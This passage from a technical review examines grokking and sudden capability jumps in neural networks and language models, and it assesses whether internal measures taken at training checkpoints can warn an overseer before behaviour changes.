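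Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, produced such crossings on purpose. They trained a three-layer network with 170 weights and no nonlinear steps on data with two features, one slightly stronger than the other. From random initial weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. They then started it in a state where it had learned only the stronger feature, reached by training with a heavier penalty on the weights. It stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the second feature. Starting with neither feature, it needed more than 10,000 epochs and learned them one at a time.

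Each batch is a random sample of the data, so the gradient steps are noisy, and eventually the noise carried the network over the barrier. The logarithm of the average waiting time rose almost linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, as the theory of heat-driven chemical reactions predicts. Doubling the batch size therefore squares the factor by which the barrier lengthens the wait, for example from 100 to 10,000. Larger batches would have the opposite effect here from the one they had on sparse parity.

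For an overseer, this is the worst of the proposed mechanisms. Before the network escapes, it fluctuates around the same state, and no part of the second feature builds up between checks. In the standard theory of such escapes, the chance of crossing the barrier in the next epoch doesn't depend on how long the network has been in that state, so even a thousand clean internal readings would not help an overseer predict the next one. To see the danger, the overseer would have to know about the other state and the height of the barrier.

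Ersoy and Wiesner placed the network in the trap, and it avoided the trap when they started it from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training falls into such traps. They also reproduced the usual grokking curve, in which test error falls late towards training error, by training on only 25 examples, again starting from the trapped state. They suggest that "grokking" may refer to several different mechanisms that look alike, which would fit the conflicting evidence.

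### Slow relaxation without a barrier

Zhang and colleagues looked for the barrier in the kind of network that first showed grokking. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 67, using half of all pairs as training data. They then estimated how many settings of the weights produce each combination of training loss and test accuracy, rather than following training. Physicists call the logarithm of such a count the entropy. A barrier would appear as a band of rare settings between the memorizing and generalizing regions, but they found no such band on either of the two tasks that the networks could learn.

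They also calculated the typical test accuracy of all the settings with a given training loss. This accuracy changed continuously as the loss fell, whereas a first-order transition would make it jump. At low training loss, typical settings generalized much better than the ones training reached. On this account, memorizing solutions are exceptions, and training reaches them because it lowers the loss too quickly.

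Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the behaviour of glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. The molecules then settle very slowly into a more stable arrangement. Similarly, a network that has memorized its training answers has tiny gradients, so it drifts slowly towards the far more numerous weight settings that generalize. Two experiments support the comparison. When the researchers held the overall size of the weights at a suitable fixed value, training stayed close to the typical settings and the delay largely disappeared. The delay also largely disappeared with a training method that adds more random movement, even though the weights grew much larger. This second result counts against theories that explain grokking only by shrinking weights.

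If this account is right, a network can pass through every stage between memorizing and generalizing, so the overseer can make the change between two checks as small as they like. They would still have to recognize the drift, and they couldn't compute the number of possible weight settings for a large model.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results overturn the first-order theory, but they acknowledge that Rubin and colleagues studied different networks and data. Their map has only two coordinates, training loss and test accuracy, so a barrier in some other direction might not show up on it. The finding is good evidence against a simple barrier in small transformers, but other networks may still have one.

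### A test with larger and larger problems

Physicists typically identify a phase transition by enlarging the system and checking whether the change sharpens. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for modular addition by increasing the modulus from 53 to 397 while keeping the same transformer. For each modulus, they varied the share of pairs used for training and ran 50 random starts. They measured how far the network's activations were concentrated in their five strongest directions. This concentration rises when a network organizes its representations, and measuring it doesn't require knowing about waves.

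At small moduli, the concentration rose gradually as the training share increased. At larger moduli, it rose more steeply and always near the same share. A statistic of the spread between random starts gave curves that crossed at a common point, at a training share of about 0.39 in the first set of runs and 0.42 in a finer set. The differences between starts also peaked near the boundary, and the peak kept growing with the modulus. If the change were merely steep, the peak would have levelled off. In the finer runs, the standard statistical comparison strongly favoured continued growth.

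Bi and colleagues compared continued growth with only one simple formula for levelling off, and the finer set had just six moduli, so the margin is less decisive than it looks. They couldn't determine whether the transition is first-order. At the two largest moduli, one statistic suggested that it is, but runs from different random starts didn't split into two groups, which they should do if two stable states coexist.

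The location of the boundary may also depend on how long the networks train. Bi and colleagues stopped training at 40,000 steps. Varma and colleagues saw networks generalize after training on 12 to 16 per cent of the pairs, some of them after millions of epochs, although they used different networks and training methods from Bi and colleagues.

The results conflict less with the glass account than the labels suggest, because a sharp boundary between amounts of data is compatible with slow, continuous change within a run. Bi and colleagues varied the amount of data and compared networks at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues kept the data at 50 per cent, on the generalizing side of the boundary, and examined what lies between memorizing and generalizing.

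For the same reason, the test doesn't measure how far a network moves between two checkpoints. The test matters more to a developer who hopes to use one run to predict the next. Near the boundary, two runs with slightly different amounts of data can end in different states, and the range of data amounts over which this happens narrows as the problem gets larger. Small runs would then show a more gradual change than the developer would see in a larger one.

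DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, also report a phase transition, but in network complexity, which does change within a run. They measure complexity by how far a network's weights can be compressed. It rises while the network memorizes and falls as the network finds a simpler pattern, but it stays high in networks trained without a penalty on complexity or weight size. An overseer could calculate this measure without knowing the task, but it would be no more specific than the sum of squared weights.

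A researcher could help distinguish steady growth from a barrier by copying a network partway along its plateau and training each copy on the same data in a different order. If a mechanism is already growing, the copies should jump at similar times, as Barak and colleagues' networks did when they shared initial weights. If noise has to carry the network over a barrier, the times should vary widely, as they did across Ersoy and Wiesner's runs. As in Lin and Wang's experiment, the result comes only after the copies have jumped, so this method suits small models and harmless abilities.

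## How early internal measures give warning when the outcome is not known

Nanda and colleagues designed their measures after working out what the finished network had learned. In 2026, several researchers tried to raise an alarm during training, mostly with quantities they could measure without knowing the circuit. To judge such an alarm, we need to know its lead time (the training time between the signal and the change in behaviour), how often it goes off in networks that memorize and never generalize, and whether the researcher fixed its threshold in advance.

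Lead times from different papers aren't directly comparable because they are measured to different end points. The 8,000-epoch lead time for excluded loss ended when test loss began to fall. In most of the newer work, the lead time ends when the network gets 95 to 99 per cent of new examples right, and by then an ordinary test would already have shown the improvement.

An earlier method tried to predict whether a network would generalize. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps. Across the combinations, oscillation strength varied in a pattern similar to that of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. Because the measurement needs only 400 steps of training,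 a developer could use it to choose which runs to watch closely. But high learning rates also strengthened the oscillations without leading to generalization. The method also doesn't predict when a network will generalize, so a developer couldn't use it to schedule an inspection.

### Activations concentrated in fewer directions

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's activations vary across all the directions available to them. They record the activations just before the final layer for 512 training examples and calculate the share of the total variation, pₖ, that lies along each of d independent directions. The normalized spectral entropy is

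H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d

The entropy H is 1 if the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it lies along a single one. Their network had 128 directions, so an even spread over 44 gives an H of about 0.78, and one over 19 gives about 0.61.

Ten one-layer transformers learned addition modulo 97 from a fifth of the pairs. Entropy started at about 0.78 and fell during the plateau, and the networks reached 99 per cent accuracy on new pairs after 14,360 steps on average. In five further runs, entropy fell as wave patterns grew in the activations, with a correlation of −0.82. By tracking entropy, an overseer could therefore have seen the network becoming more organized without knowing to look for waves.

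The alarm level that Truong and colleagues give, a critical entropy of 0.609, is less convincing. It is the average entropy of the ten networks when they reached 99 per cent accuracy. The individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks must have generalized while still above the average, as did three of the five further runs, at 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. Truong and colleagues nonetheless report that every run fell below the critical level before generalizing.

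The paper's average lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different alarm, which goes off when entropy falls by more than 0.05 within five measurements, or 1,000 steps. This alarm went off before the network reached 99 per cent accuracy in all ten runs. On a table of the ways to rearrange five objects, it went off early in only five of ten runs, because the networks generalized much sooner and left less time for it to register a fall. Their entropy averaged 0.655 when they generalized, so an overseer who waited for it to reach 0.609 would typically have waited too long.

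Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of steps left before generalization:

steps left = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.70, the formula predicts about 4,700 more steps before the network generalizes. The margin of error is about 6,000 steps either way, so the network could generalize almost immediately or need more than 10,000 more steps. The paper's much smaller error figure, about 4 per cent, applies to forecasts made just before generalization, when they are least useful.

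Entropy can also fall in a network that never generalizes. The researchers trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but after 80,000 steps the network still got almost no new pairs right. A fall in entropy shows that activations have become more concentrated, but not whether that concentration is useful.

To test whether falling entropy causes generalization, Truong and colleagues blended each example's activations with a tenth of another example's during training. This kept the entropy higher and delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps. When they also matched the size of the weights to that in ordinary training, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, so a change in weight size doesn't explain it. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but the blending also changes the training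 task, because the network has to answer from mixed activations. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such side effects.

### Activations grouped by answer

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a geometric alarm, the inter/intra-class distance ratio. It sorts held-out examples into groups with the same correct answer. In addition modulo 97, for instance, 1 + 2 and 50 + 50 belong together because both give 3. The ratio is

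ILDR = (average squared distance between group centres) / (average squared distance of examples from their own group's centre)

The ratio rises as the network's activations form tight, well-separated groups. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this level using one run and kept it for the others. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm went off between 500 and 1,300 steps before the network reached 95 per cent accuracy, and 950 steps before on average. The networks reached that accuracy between steps 4,200 and 5,900.

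Much of this lead fell within the period when the network's answers were already improving. In five other runs, Golwala checked accuracy on held-out examples 200 steps after the alarm and found 7, 32, 35, 37 and 99 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent expected from guessing among 97 answers. Testing accuracy would have caught most of these improvements at about the same time. Anyone who can calculate ILDR can also run that test, because both require the correct answers to the held-out examples.

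The length of the warning varied widely across other tasks, though Golwala ran most of them only once. On the rearrangements of five objects, the alarm came 14,800 steps before the network generalized at step 20,200. With 40 per cent of the multiplication table in training, it came 500 steps too late, and with 50 per cent it gave no lead. Those two networks generalized at about step 3,000, just when the alarm's baseline measurement was due. An overseer who doesn't know how long a run will take can't know when to measure the baseline. Golwala reports no false-alarm rate for networks that only memorize.

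Golwala also cut weight decay to a tenth of its value when the alarm went off, which delayed generalization from about step 5,600 to about step 16,300 on average. This confirms that weight decay affects when the network generalizes, but not that ILDR does, because Golwala never changed ILDR independently.

Another claimed precursor had the same problem. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) withdraws its first version's claim that synchronization among a network's wave patterns causes grokking, because the supporting experiment changed weight decay and never manipulated synchronization. It also withdraws the claim that synchronization was the earliest available predictor, because memorization comes earlier and synchronization poorly predicts when grokking happens.

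### Trials on other tasks and on networks that never generalize

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, did carry an alarm unchanged from one kind of task to others. The method tests whether the order of training steps matters. Starting from a checkpoint, it takes one gradient step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B. It then returns to the checkpoint and takes the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is

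D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after each order, ηg_A and ηg_B are the steps on A and B from the checkpoint, and the bars mean length. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere nearby, the order makes no difference and D is zero. Curvature makes D larger. The measurement needs only training examples, not knowledge of the task.

The alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. Xu set this rule on modular arithmetic, then tested it on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in Dyck it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Among runs that generalized, the alarm came before generalization in 11 of 12 on SCAN and all 15 on Dyck, by 200 to 112,000 steps.

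These lead times also depend on which accuracy milestone is used as the endpoint. In three Dyck runs with the same settings, the alarm went off at step 200. The networks reached a sustained 98 per cent accuracy at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the alarm led by 2,700 to 7,300 steps. But they first reached 95 per cent at steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000, and measured to that point the lead was only 400 to 1,200 steps. Because the alarm went off at the same step in all three runs, its timing could not be used to predict which network would generalize first.

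The evidence on false alarms is weak. Xu reports none because the six control runs, trained without weight decay, never generalized, but an overseer needs to know how many of those runs set off the alarm. In the earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never generalized, well above the rule's tenfold threshold. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, found defects 10 to 1,000 times higher in generalizing runs than in the controls. A higher alarm threshold might therefore distinguish generalizing runs from controls, but a developer would need finished runs of both kinds to set it.

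The interventions gave mixed results. Increasing the defect with a single push to the weights roughly halved the time to generalization on Dyck, had no effect on modular arithmetic, and kept the SCAN network from generalizing within its training budget. Suppressing updates outside the main directions of training delayed or prevented generalization on all three tasks, but restricting a network's updates could slow many kinds of learning.

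Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, counted false alarms on modular addition. They tracked the probability a network assigned to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples, and fitted a linear rule to how these probabilities changed over a short stretch of training. Their alarm goes off when the rule's error exceeds ten times its baseline in two consecutive stretches.

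In a test on new runs, the alarm went off in four of the five networks that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps before they reached 99 per cent accuracy. It also went off in six of the twelve that didn't, so only four of its ten alarms were right. An overseer who stopped training at every alarm would have interrupted half the harmless runs. A more sensitive setting detected all five networks that grokked but gave eleven false alarms. On another group of runs, the original setting missed every network that grokked.

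A larger trial shows why an alarm that works well can fail when the training method changes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used 466 runs on modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits, and allowed false alarms in at most 5 per cent of the runs that never generalized. On the digit images, a forecaster that combined several measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on held-out runs, about 60 per cent of the delay. It had learned to rule out false alarms by weight size, and its lead collapsed when Howe changed training so that weight size no longer went with generalization.

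Alarm levels fitted to either arithmetic or images didn't work on the other. Some arithmetic networks formed the expected internal structure but never generalized. They showed stronger signs of progress than the successful networks did before generalizing, and no forecaster could stay within the 5 per cent limit. One measure, which could be calculated without the correct answers, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It failed on new runs because it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to training.

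### Forecasts from a known precursor

Howe had more success with induction, an ability whose precursor researchers already knew. A model with this ability predicts the next symbol in a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current symbol last time. Induction relies on an attention head that looks back at the previous symbol. In 30 small transformers with identical settings, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and that head formed a median of 975 steps earlier. A falling training loss could rank the runs equally well by how early induction appeared, but it gave only 50 steps of warning.

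Howe then predicted, before training more networks, that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right for all ten runs of a wider network and for nine of ten on a new artificial language. The alarm never went off in networks that couldn't learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer.

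The precursor alone was not a reliable warning when it also helped with something other than induction. Howe designed a language in which looking back at the previous symbol helped with ordinary prediction. In all ten runs where induction was impossible, the head that looks back formed anyway and set off the alarm. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same check removed these false alarms, but the alarm then depended partly on the model's behaviour.

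Halving the learning rate or the batch size also more than doubled the lead, so a fixed number of steps no longer predicted when induction would appear. A proportional rule did better. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 would put it at about step 5,950. Howe set a range around the 1.19 figure in advance, and the range held for five runs at a new learning rate.

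This is the best evidence that an overseer could get a dated warning during a first run at new settings. Such a warning requires knowing the precursor and having finished runs to compare against, including some in which the ability could not form. Howe notes that most capabilities people worry about have no known precursor, and that a frontier developer has only one run of its largest model.

### A plateau with almost no visible progress

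The strongest evidence against relying on a long internal warning still comes from the odd-or-even task, where Lin and Wang saw restricted loss move only about 50 epochs before test loss. The correct outputs for all 48 × 48 pairs form a checkerboard when arranged in a grid. Lin and Wang calculated restricted loss by keeping only the checkerboard part of the network's outputs and the outputs' overall average.

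They also tried measures based on Barak and colleagues' work on sparse parity. The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early in training. The share of the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until about the time the network generalized. In a larger set of 30 runs, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4 per cent of what it was when the network first fitted the training data. By all of these measures, the network would have seemed settled.

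Of 1,000 networks trained on this task, only 177 reached 95 per cent accuracy, and 105 of those had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs followed by a quick rise. Lin and Wang tested the measures on four of these 105.

The researchers did detect an earlier shift when they briefly changed the weight decay. These tests were part of a larger experiment on 70 runs: 30 on the odd-or-even task, 24 on sparse parity and 16 on modular addition. In each run, they took a starting point every 25 epochs, from when the network had fitted its training data until 1,000 epochs before it reached 95 per cent accuracy. This gave them 23,926 starting points in total.

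At each one, they made ten copies of the complete training state. For 500 epochs, they raised weight decay in five copies and lowered it in the other five, by amounts from 0.05 to 0.25. On the odd-or-even task, where weight decay was normally 5, these changes were only 1 to 5 per cent. They then trained every copy, 239,260 in all, until it generalized or reached epoch 40,000.

In the example run on the odd-or-even task, changes in weight decay began to have an orderly effect on the timing of generalization between about epochs 5,000 and 5,500, while the original network was still at chance on new pairs. From then on, larger changes shifted the timing more. The effect became orderly in the other two tasks as well. With a different penalty on the weights, the direction of the effect also became consistent before generalization, but larger changes did not clearly have larger effects until later.

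Lin and Wang also compared the solutions that the branches reached. They took the weights of the original network and each branch at 95 per cent accuracy, and measured test loss along the straight line between them. A ridge of high loss often separated the original from branches altered early, which suggests that those branches had found a different solution. The ridge nearly disappeared for branches altered later, so a late change in weight decay mostly affected when the network generalized rather than which solution it reached.

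An early disturbance has more time to grow, which could explain part of this pattern. To check, the researchers compared disturbances introduced only 500 epochs apart and followed both for several thousand epochs. The earlier ones sent the weights in clearly different directions, while the later ones left them close to the original path. This supports a real reorganization during the plateau, though the comparison covers only three runs.

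An overseer can't detect that reorganization from a checkpoint, because the response is known only after the branches have generalized. In the example run, ten branches started at epoch 5,500 would each need roughly 4,000 more epochs, or 40,000 in total, about four times the length of the original run. The overseer could instead train a single unaltered copy for 4,000 epochs and observe the outcome directly.

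### How often to check

If a signal is visible for L epochs before behaviour changes, and checks run every S epochs, an average of L/S checks fall in that period. When L is smaller than S, L/S is the chance that any check falls in it. The table applies this to checks every 1,000 epochs, or every 1,000 steps where the researchers counted steps.

| Measure and task | Typical lead | Checks within the lead | False alarms in networks that never generalized |
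|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss, addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 8,000 | 8 | None in the one run plotted |
| Linear-rule error, addition (Wang and colleagues) | 1,068 | About 1 | 6 of 12 |
| Fall in spectral entropy, addition (Truong and colleagues) | 1,020 | About 1 | Entropy also collapsed in one perceptron |
| ILDR, multiplication (Golwala) | 950 | About 1 | No rate reported |
| Restricted loss, odd or even (Lin and Wang) | 50 | 0.05, or one chance in twenty | No rate reported |

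The table makes the three measures with leads of about 1,000 steps look better than they are, because it counts each lead up to the point when the network reaches 95 or 99 per cent accuracy. Their alarms also compare several readings or need a baseline, and the researchers measured spectral entropy every 200 steps and ILDR every 100. An overseer taking one reading every 1,000 steps couldn't use the entropy alarm as designed, because it depends on a fall across five measurements.

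More frequent checks would catch short signals but raise more false alarms. To be certain of one reading during a 50-epoch signal, an overseer would have to check every 50 epochs. For a network that takes 9,600 epochs to generalize, that means about 190 checks instead of nine. If each check had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run would rise from about 9 per cent to about 85 per cent. The overseer would also have to choose the spacing without knowing how long the signal would last. During the plateau, a network whose signal will last 8,000 epochs and one whose signal will last 50 can have the same scores, near perfect on the training data and poor on everything else.

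## Sudden changes in the training of large language models

Nanda and Lieberum doubted that grokking as such matters for large language models, because these models see most of their training text only about once, while the addition network went through the same training pairs 40,000 times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the amount of data and the weight decay also differ. It concludes that nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments apply to pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text.

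An overseer who inspects checkpoints needs to know whether large models change abruptly and, if they do, whether anything inside them changes first. This is true even if the abrupt changes aren't grokking in the strict sense. Researchers have seen abrupt changes in models with as many as 14 billion weights, but there is much less evidence that something inside the models changed first.

### Induction heads

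The best-known abrupt change in language models is the appearance of induction, the ability that Howe forecast in small transformers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it in 34 transformers of different sizes.

The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "the cat sat" and the model has just read "the cat" for a second time. At the first occurrence, one head copied information about "cat" into the model's representation of the next word, "sat". The second head, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The circuit works for any pair of tokens (words or fragments of words), including random pairs that never occurred in training.

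Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th to measure how much the model gains from what it has already read. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. For large models, the rise came about 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training.

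The change also showed up as a small bump in the overall loss, which briefly fell faster in this window but fell more and more slowly everywhere else. The loss averages over so many kinds of prediction that a new ability such as arithmetic would barely change it, so even a small bump indicates a widespread change. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

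Olsson and colleagues have good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models. One-layer transformers, which can't pass one head's output to another, never improved much. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads, one-layer models did improve, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models also removed much of the gain from context. The researchers didn't run this test on their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly that the heads appeared at about the same time as the improvement.

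The researchers scored every attention head on how well it picked out the right token in repeated random text, and the scores rose in the same window as the behaviour. That timing is discouraging for an overseer, but the researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so they could have missed a short lead. Howe's later result suggests that an overseer could look for half the circuit instead, since in small transformers the head that attends to the previous token formed well before induction appeared.

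*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also reports that, on a small synthetic task, induction circuits formed together with a sudden drop in loss. Before the drop, the network had narrowed its answer to the two labels in its input and was guessing between them. First-layer heads contributed to those early predictions, but by the end of training, cutting their direct link to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. The network was therefore using different parts to produce its answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, in controlled settings many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually, and the sharp change comes from their combined effect. A developer who tracked the heads one by one might therefore see steady growth even when the network's behaviour changes suddenly.

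### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Apart from that bump, the loss curves of large models look smooth. Nanda and Lieberum suspected that such curves are sums of many sudden drops, and a simple calculation shows how that could work. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each of which matters for one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 within 100 steps. If the model learns them at even intervals over 100,000 steps, the overall loss falls by 0.002 every 100 steps, in an almost straight line that hides the individual drops.

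*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives a partial example from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. In one altered version, the ability to use short runs of neighbouring words improved in a series of jumps, one for each length of run, while the loss on held-out text fell smoothly. In the standard version the jumps seemed to happen all at once, perhaps because the researchers had saved fewer checkpoints at that stage. If so, an overseer who relies on widely spaced checkpoints could also mistake a series of jumps for a single one.

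Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate the jumps without deciding in advance which skills to look for. It has three steps:

1. At a series of checkpoints, find the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the loss curve most sharply.
2. For each example, calculate how much of the change in its loss came from movement along each of these directions. This is roughly the slope of the example's loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved, with a correction for curvature.
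3. Group together the examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

The researchers first tried POLCA on a network with 9 million weights that added three-digit numbers. Some digits of a sum require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, a skill that doesn't stand out in the ordinary loss curves. When the researchers grouped digits by ordinary loss, at most 51 per cent of the digits in any group involved carrying. When they used POLCA, 97 per cent of the digits in the best group did. About 36 per cent of POLCA's groups had a sudden change after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

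In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The loss on these groups also changed suddenly along particular directions, while their ordinary loss changed smoothly.

The results support the sum-of-small-changes hypothesis, but less directly than the 36 per cent figure suggests. A jump along one direction may not produce a jump in what the model can do, because movement in other directions can offset it. The figure also depends on the choice of directions, and fell to 3 per cent when Kangaslahti and colleagues used random ones. To use POLCA, a developer needs the complete run, because the method discards directions along which the loss rose from start to finish and then compares whole curves. It can therefore show that a smooth stretch contained sudden changes,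 but only after the run has finished.

### Grokking during pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a 7-billion-weight language model whose checkpoints are public. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, about 120,000 steps apart, and 10,000 samples of training text from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They counted a sample as memorized from the point when its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To test generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and ran it on standard benchmarks.

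The researchers found no single moment when the whole model grokked. The model memorized different samples at different times, and benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after it had memorized enough of them. Mathematics and code needed far more memorized samples than the other areas. The researchers then matched groups of training samples with groups of similar test questions. In the mathematics pairs they plotted, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the matching text had settled, and the delay was longer for text the model had memorized later.

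This is a looser sense of grokking than in the addition network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a sample can settle before the model has seen it, so "memorized" here doesn't mean stored by repetition. The jumps are also partly a product of how they grouped the questions. Each group contains questions that the model began to answer consistently at the same checkpoint, so the group's accuracy had to rise there. The delays are therefore more informative than the sharpness of the jumps.

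The internal measures use OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Li and colleagues recorded which experts contributed most to processing a sample in each layer, as a string of numbers. Their first measure is the number of edits needed to turn one sample's string into another's. Their second is how consistent the routing is from one layer to the next for a single sample.

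Early in training, most samples took similar routes, which then diverged as the model memorized. After the loss on a group of samples settled, the routes of related samples became more alike again, which suggests that the model had begun to process them in a shared way. Samples from different areas showed no such trend. Routes converged fastest in the early layers and became more varied in the last one.

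Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy closely. Their correlations with accuracy were between −0.93 and −0.98 for the distance between routes and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency, while those for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. But Li and colleagues used only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its steady rise, which leaves fewer than ten points for each area. Two quantities that each move steadily in one direction over so few points will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The figures show that routing changed along with behaviour, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how far ahead of behaviour it changed, if at all.

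An overseer also couldn't reproduce the measurements partway through a run, because Li and colleagues decide which samples the model has memorized by comparing each sample's loss with its loss at the final checkpoint. A developer could instead use a rule based only on past checkpoints, but would have to test whether the measures still worked.

### Long stretches with almost no reward

After pretraining, developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by abrupt improvement at this stage. A 4-billion-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, showed the pattern on programming puzzles and on code that simulates bouncing balls. A 14-billion-weight model, Nemotron-14B, showed it on another set of puzzles. In one run, the model's performance collapsed with further training.

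The paper calls this "RL grokking", but the score is the share of training problems on which the model's code passes every test, so the result doesn't involve a gap between training and test performance. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing scores like this one can make gradual improvement look like a jump.

In reinforcement learning, however, an all-or-nothing score can affect the learning as well as the measurement. Consider a model that is rewarded only if it gets all 40 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. At 95 per cent, it succeeds about once in eight. The same small improvement in accuracy per step raises the average reward about 800 times as much at 95 per cent as at 80 per cent, so the training signal is much stronger once the model begins to succeed. A finer score would show an overseer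 how often the model got each step right, but learning would still speed up in this way because training uses the all-or-nothing reward.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a simplified model that trains on a mixture of shorter and longer tasks. When each length is much harder than the one before, the model learns the lengths in order, and each new length begins with a long period of almost no reward followed by a rapid rise. During the plateau, the few rewards come mostly from lucky guesses, so the gradient is mostly noise and an internal check would find little, as with the networks that needed noise to cross a barrier.

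The theorem does suggest a behavioural warning. If a model masters tasks in order of length, a developer who sees it succeed at one length knows which length to watch next, but not when the jump will come. The developer would need versions of the dangerous task at several lengths, and the warning would fail if the model learned the long version without first learning the short ones. Neither work reports an internal signal that came before the rise.

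### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

To see whether a language model's internals change before its behaviour does, a researcher first has to recognize the same internal component at different checkpoints. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any given text. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as plural nouns. All the checkpoints share the dictionary, but each feature has a separate strength at each checkpoint, so a researcher can plot when it appeared and whether it lasted.

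Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, which have 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features existed in the untrained network, and most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Around the same point, the directions that represented most features turned almost at right angles to their earlier ones. Some features then strengthened gradually, while others appeared abruptly.

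In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features involved in induction mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That order fits the two-part circuit, in which the induction head depends on a head that attends to the previous token. More complex features also tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100, so an overseer couldn't use complexity to predict when a particular feature would appear.

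In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared features directly with behaviour in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models of about 1 billion weights. They tested whether the models could match verbs to their subjects, as in "the teachers are". Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, the score for guessing, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, so the rise happened between about steps 64 and 2,000. The turning point that Ge and colleagues found at step 1,000 in other Pythia models is within that range, so at this resolution the features and the behaviour changed together.

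Accuracy stayed level from 4 billion tokens to the end of training at 286 billion, but the features behind it kept changing. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to correct answers at each checkpoint. Early on, important features included detectors for word fragments, such as the "ans" in "vans". By the end, features for whole grammatical categories had become more important. Across the three checkpoints they compared, about 99 per cent of the measured effect of one preposition detector came at the last. In OLMo, activations kept changing until 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion.

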